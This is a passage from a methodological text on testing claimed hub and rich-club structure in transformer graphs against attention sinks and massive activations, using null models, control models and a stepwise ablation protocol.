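For the five-token example, this gives exactly the observed values. But such a short text can provide little evidence. If token 5 gave its whole 0.2 to token 2, token 2's total would rise from 0.42 to 0.57, but one shuffle in four would produce the same result.

Many heads tend to attend to nearby tokens, and shuffling rows also destroys this pattern. Suppose a head gives 0.8 to the first token and 0.2 to the previous one. In a text of 512 tokens, token 500 receives 0.2, about 39 times its average under the row shuffle. Only about 2.5% of shuffles would give it that much, so the result would pass a standard significance test. Yet every token from the second to the second-last receives the same 0.2, so the head has no hub apart from the sink. A better null for such heads also keeps the average weight at each distance, estimated over many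 texts.

Neuroscientists have faced the same problem. Betzel, Medaglia and colleagues (2018), in *The modular organization of human anatomical brain networks*, showed that a standard measure finds strong modules even in artificial networks whose connections depend only on distance. When they used a null model that accounted for distance, the modules they found in real brains changed. The standard method spread the members of the rich club over many modules, which made them look like bridges, whereas the new one tended to place them in the same modules. The rich club's apparent role therefore depended on the choice of null model, though neither result is simply the true one.

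The null for a channel graph should be built by shuffling activations, since a degree-preserving null takes the hubs' degrees as given. The analyst should leave all values at the flagged tokens in place and shuffle the rest separately for each channel. Shuffling every token would also break up the shared spike, making it look like highly significant coordination. Two channels that jump by 10 standard deviations at the same token have a correlation of 0.16, while the correlations of fully shuffled channels vary around zero by about 0.04. Keeping the flagged tokens in place means the null includes whatever connectivity the spike alone can create, and a channel's strength has to exceed that level before it is called a hub. In models that take images and text, the analyst should also shuffle each kind of token separately.

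### Null models that keep the order of the layers

Information in a transformer moves from earlier to later layers and, in a causal model, only from earlier to later tokens. Ordinary edge swaps ignore both rules and produce connections no transformer could have. *Random acyclic networks* (Karrer and Newman, 2009) describes a null model for networks with such an order, including feed-forward neural networks. It keeps every node's incoming and outgoing degree and lets edges point only from later to earlier nodes. To generate a random network, the analyst goes through the nodes in order and connects each outgoing edge to a random free incoming slot at an earlier node.

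Preserving token order in the null model can change whether a graph appears to have a rich club. Suppose every token links to each earlier token with the same probability, so that the graph is random apart from its order. The earliest tokens then have the most incoming links, and the first tenth have about 5.3 times as many links among themselves as an ordinary directed null with the same degrees predicts. This is because early tokens have few outgoing links, all of which must go to other early tokens, while the ordinary null lets them go anywhere. If the null also preserves the order, the ratio is 1. Karrer and Newman make a similar point about preferential attachment, a model of network growth in which new nodes are more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. Once they accounted for the order of the nodes, the network was "simply a random graph".

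Two related null models are useful in special cases. *Random graph models for directed acyclic networks* (2009) adds a version that fixes only the expected number of edges. *Exploring the randomness of Directed Acyclic Networks* (2010) also preserves the separate pieces of a graph, which matters if thresholding has broken the graph up.

A simple order is still not enough for graphs of heads, because heads in the same layer work in parallel and can't affect one another directly. The analyst can swap end points only between edges that connect the same two layers, which preserves all degrees and the number of edges between each pair of layers. Small graphs may allow few such swaps, so the analyst should report how much the randomised graphs differ from the original.

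No study appears to have reported a rich-club coefficient for a transformer, so there are no published values to compare with and without sinks or massive activations. The closest work is the small-world study by Huang and colleagues. Its null model preserves degrees but not layers, and its main text describes no check for sinks. If heads resembled only those in nearby layers, and the closest 25% of pairs became edges, the small-world index would be about 2.4, higher than the study measured for any of its six models on the easier question set. A null model that also preserved the layer structure would show how much of the measured index comes from depth.

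The result also depends on which degree defines the club and how density is calculated. Smith, Hacker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Rich Clubs and Configuration Models on General Directed Hypergraphs*, define directed clubs by incoming, outgoing or total degree, and these can select different nodes. They calculate density over both directions of every pair, so a club's density in a causal graph can't exceed 0.5 even if the club has every possible edge.

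*How Rich is the Rich-Club?* (2026) adds that the normalised ratio doesn't show how dense the club is compared with the whole network. A network can have a dense core without a high ratio, or the reverse. Reporting both numbers is sensible, but it won't expose an artefact. In the earlier examples, a spike at a single token produced a fully connected core in both graphs, with a ratio of 1 in one and 4.8 in the other.

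### Control models

An untrained model is a weak control. It has the causal mask, which Wu and colleagues showed is enough to draw influence towards the first token over many layers, but it lacks learned sinks and massive activations. A hub that is missing from the untrained model must have come from training, but it could still be a sink rather than part of a useful circuit, since training produces both.

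Models trained to work without sinks or massive activations are a stronger control because they can still do the task. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with both, either or neither, all with perplexities between 10.0 and 10.1. The standard model has both. Sandwich normalisation for queries and keys keeps the sinks but shrinks the largest activation to 92, and a gate for each head removes most of both. Training only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 5,120 lowers the sink ratio to 8.0% but leaves massive activations, the largest of which is 42,365.

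If massive activations cause a hub, it should disappear in the sandwich and gated models. If sinks cause it, it should disappear in the gated model and weaken in the long-context one. A hub that remains in all four models has some other cause.

These controls are not perfect. A value of 92 could still be a jump of many standard deviations in a channel that normally varies little, so the analyst must measure the jump as well as the value's size. The long-context model may have more sinks than its ratio suggests, because the ratio comes from short texts. The same function can be in different channels in different models, so the comparison should use whole-graph properties or hub function rather than channel numbers.

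### An ordered protocol

The following protocol starts with the tests that take the least work. The analyst should choose the thresholds, the measure of degree and the null model before looking at the results, and should select hubs using one set of texts and test them on another.

| Step | Test | Result that defeats the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Flag | Apply the detectors for sinks, massive activations, outlier channels and registers | The node is the first token of a causal model |
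| 2. Recompute | Build the graph with and without the flagged nodes or tokens | An unflagged hub loses its rank, or the club disappears, and deleting similar unflagged nodes has less effect |
| 3. Compare | Use a null that keeps the mask, the flagged tokens and the layers | The hub or club is no stronger than in the null |
| 4. Mean-ablate | Replace the node's activity by its average at the same position over many texts | Performance on the task doesn't change |
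| 5. Vary the sources | Change two relevant pieces of the input, separately and together | The node responds to neither or only one, or its response doesn't affect the answer |
| 6. Repeat | Use other training runs, model families and controls without sinks or massive activations | The hub appears only where the suspect component does |

Step 2 can't show whether a flagged node is a real hub, because deleting a node always removes it from the ranking. A full stop with massive activations, for instance, still has to go through steps 4 and 5. This problem doesn't arise when the nodes are channels or heads, because the analyst can drop the flagged tokens and keep the nodes.

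Ablating one component in step 4 may change little because other components hold the same information, as may happen with registers in vision transformers. The analyst should then ablate them together. If performance still doesn't change, the task doesn't need the variation in any of them.

For step 5, suppose a text gives the populations of two towns and the model has to name the larger one. The analyst changes the first number, then the second, then both, keeping the text the same length. A node that responds only to the first number is a relay. If a node responds to both, the analyst copies its activity from one version of the text into another in which the other town is larger. If copying the activity never changes the model's answer, there is no evidence that the model uses the node's combination of the two numbers.

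A failure in step 6 is weaker evidence against the claim than a failure in an earlier step. Two models can solve a task in different ways, so a hub that is missing from one could still be real in the other. The result is most informative if the two models differ only in whether they have the suspect component.

The nearly 40 stable hubs reported by Zheng and colleagues would be a good first case. Disabling them did much more damage than disabling random channels, which lowered the models' accuracy by less than 1%. The damage is therefore not just the effect of losing any 1% of channels, but it may still come from the loss of constants.

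The analyst would start by dropping the first token and any others with massive activations, and counting how many of the 40 channels remain hubs. They would then compare those channels' strength with their strength in shuffled data that keep the spikes. If the channels passed both tests, the analyst would repeat the ablation, this time replacing each channel's values with their average, calculated separately for first tokens, other flagged tokens and ordinary tokens. If accuracy then stayed the same, the damage in the original experiment would have come from removing constants, and the claim that these channels integrate information for that task would fail.
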